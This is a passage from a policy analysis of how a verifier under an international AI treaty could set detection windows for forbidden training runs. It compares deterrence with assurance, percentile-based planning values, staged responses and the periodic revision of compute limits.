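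A verifier can count on concealment to slow a training run only at a site it already monitors. The operator of an undiscovered site has no meter to deceive and can train normally. Even at a monitored site, a cheater may not try to conceal the run, so the verifier must also be able to catch one who trains at full speed and hopes nobody will notice.

The penalty, like the losses from training across many small sites, matters only for a capability limit. Wasted operations also count toward a legal limit, so the cheater exceeds it on the same day with or without the penalty.

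Nobody knows whether the 93% figure would hold for a very large model, or whether a cheater could find a more efficient method that nobody has tested. Until there is evidence from large clusters, a verifier should treat the penalty as a possible bonus at monitored sites and leave it out of the planning value.

### Assurance and deterrence

Monitoring can serve two purposes, assurance and deterrence. Assurance means the other parties can rely on the verifier to stop a forbidden run if someone starts one. Deterrence means a government considering a forbidden run expects to do better by complying. Monitoring can be good enough for deterrence but much too weak for assurance.

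In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a run in time is enough to deter the follower. The table compares this with the 89% used for assurance above, again with 30 days reserved for response:

| Length of run | Average time to detection that deters (32%) | Average time to detection that assures (89%) |
|---|---|---|
| 58.5 days | 74 days | 12.8 days |
| 110 days | 209 days | 35.8 days |
| 164 days | 350 days | 60 days |

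Under Gan's payoffs, monitoring that takes 60 days on average to detect a violation would deter even an impossibly fast cheater with a 58.5-day run, because the cheater would have a 38% chance of being caught. But a cheater that went ahead anyway would succeed 62% of the time. For any length of run, assurance, with an 89% chance of catching the cheater, takes nearly six times as much monitoring as deterrence, with a 32% chance.

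The 32% threshold depends on Gan's illustrative payoffs. *A system overview* uses a simpler rule, borrowed from cryptography, that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. The loss must be more than about 2.6 times the gain if the chance of detection is 38%, but only about 1.1 times if it is 89%. Heavier penalties can therefore replace some monitoring if the purpose is deterrence, but they can't stop a run that has already started.

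Typical throughput is more relevant to deterrence, because a cheater deciding whether to start has to allow for its own likely delays. Suppose its engineers promise to finish in 110 days, but its leaders expect breakdowns and staffing problems to stretch the run to 220. If detection takes 60 days on average, the leaders should expect a 96% chance that the verifier stops them, compared with 74% for a 110-day run. An assurance calculation can't include these delays, because a cheater that starts anyway may avoid them and finish in 110 days.

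Deterrence also depends on what the cheater believes. Leaders may trust an overconfident engineer or overlook a risk, and the verifier can't see their estimates. A verifier that relies on typical delays to discourage cheating would have too little time to stop a cheater who underestimates those delays.

The threatened response also has to be believable. In Gan's model, each country threatens to resume its own AI development if the other cheats. But in the scenario the model follows, the risk of catastrophe is so high that for the first 6.1 months of the pause, the leader would rather stay paused than race, even after discovering that the follower is cheating. During those months, no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible later only because safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous.

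Some governments may not care about hiding a violation. Shavit assumes a cheater who will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant, and *An International Agreement* notes that methods for detecting covert violations don't prevent open ones. A state in a crisis might start a training run openly and try to finish it before others can respond. For that case, the verifier needs a fast response and a detection window based on how quickly a capable team could finish.

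### Rules for setting the planning value

A verifier could use the 5th percentile of its estimates, or the best speed that anyone has demonstrated plus a margin. The table applies both rules to the reference case. A legal limit is fixed at 10^26 FLOP, but the computation needed to reach a capability limit is uncertain by a factor of three either way and falls threefold a year. The second rule uses a 10% margin and, for the capability limit, the low end of the uncertainty range.

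| Rule | Legal limit | Capability limit | Capability limit six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 119 days | 52 days | 30 days |
| Best demonstrated speed plus 10% | 100 days | 33 days | 19 days |
| Median, for comparison | 164 days | 164 days | 95 days |

Planning on a stated percentile makes the accepted risk explicit. Engineers can estimate how often a run would finish within 119 days, and governments can decide whether a 5% chance is tolerable. This rule suits a legal threshold fairly well because utilization and availability have been measured on real clusters.

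The case for publishing a percentile is weaker for a capability limit, where the percentile can look more objective than the guess about C it depends on. Governments also can't tell from a percentile how often the verifier would succeed. If detection takes 60 days on average, the verifier would catch about 88% of runs across the whole range for the legal limit but only about 80% for the capability limit, although the median window is 164 days in both cases.

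The verifier can plan on *the best demonstrated speed plus a margin*, which doesn't require a probability distribution for the cheater's speed. For the reference case, the verifier starts with 55% utilization and 97% availability, then adds 10% to the utilization to allow for unpublished progress. This rule is a good choice for a legal threshold because each side can check the evidence, and neither can shorten the window by positing a hypothetical, faster cheater or lengthen it by citing a badly run cluster.

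The parties could measure chip speed together on a test cluster, so neither has to reveal how well its own data centers work. Daley recommends joint testing with agreed assumptions about the cheater, independent replication and published confidence intervals. The test should report FLOP per second for each chip, not a percentage of peak.

The 10% margin is the rule's weak point, because no good evidence supports it and a move to well-tuned 8-bit training could raise the speed by half. If a record comes from unusually favourable hardware or a short test, the rule gives too short a window. For a capability limit, the bigger problem is that the rule does not account for C, so a verifier that measures speed carefully could still plan on a window several times too long.

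The verifier could set separate windows for raising an alert and for acting, using the short one to decide when to ask questions and requiring stronger evidence before it imposes serious penalties. An unexplained rise in power use might lead first to a request for records, then to an inspection, and only then to sanctions. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as more intensive inspections or the suspension of reciprocal market access. Responding in stages reduces the harm from planning on best-case throughput, because most false alarms would end with an explanation.

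A cheater can use each stage to gain time. If the verifier plans on 110 days and reserves 30 for the final response, it has 80 days to detect and confirm the violation. Three 15-day stages of questioning would leave 35 days for detection. Each stage therefore needs a deadline, and a refusal to cooperate should move the case forward automatically. Shavit likewise treats refusal as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit.

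At declared sites, the verifier can also act early in a way that is easy to undo. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes that when inspectors can't establish what chips are doing, operators switch them off and the verifier checks that they stay off. If the shutdown was a mistake, the owner loses some computing time, but the run can resume from its last saved copy. If the treaty sets a legal threshold, the shutdown can happen before the run passes it. This doesn't help at a site the verifier hasn't located, or in a state that refuses to comply.

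These windows need scheduled revision because none stays valid for long if C falls or the cheater gains chips. In Gan's example, a one-year response standard is adequate at the start of a pause, but a secret advance that begins 12 months later needs only 8.6 months to catch up. A verifier that finds it after ten months meets the standard but is too late. Shavit notes that inspectors must also check more chips as chips and training methods improve.

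A verifier that revises its window every six months should plan from the start on the window expected at the end of that period. For the capability limit, this means 30 days instead of 52 at the 5th percentile. The verifier can revise a legal-threshold window less often because the limit doesn't change, but it still needs to check for new number formats, better software and additional chips.

Revising the window can fail for political reasons. International scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for verifying the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and Daley says that AI would need much shorter cycles. If every revision requires a new agreement, a state that benefits from the old window can block the change. The treaty could instead shorten the window by a fixed factor every six months unless the parties agree on evidence for a different value. The default factor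 would be a guess, but a delay in negotiations would no longer give a cheater more time.

For a capability limit, more frequent revision won't be enough. With 30 days reserved for response, the 5th-percentile window leaves 22 days for detection at first and none after six months. To restore the 119 days of the legal-threshold case at six months, the verifier would have to be confident that the hidden stock was at most about 5,000 chips.

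*How to Catch a GPU* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. As violations require less computation, finding hidden sites becomes unworkable before controlling new chips or monitoring declared ones does. The paper reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A treaty that limits capabilities would have to find most of those chips early, while a secret run still takes long enough to catch.
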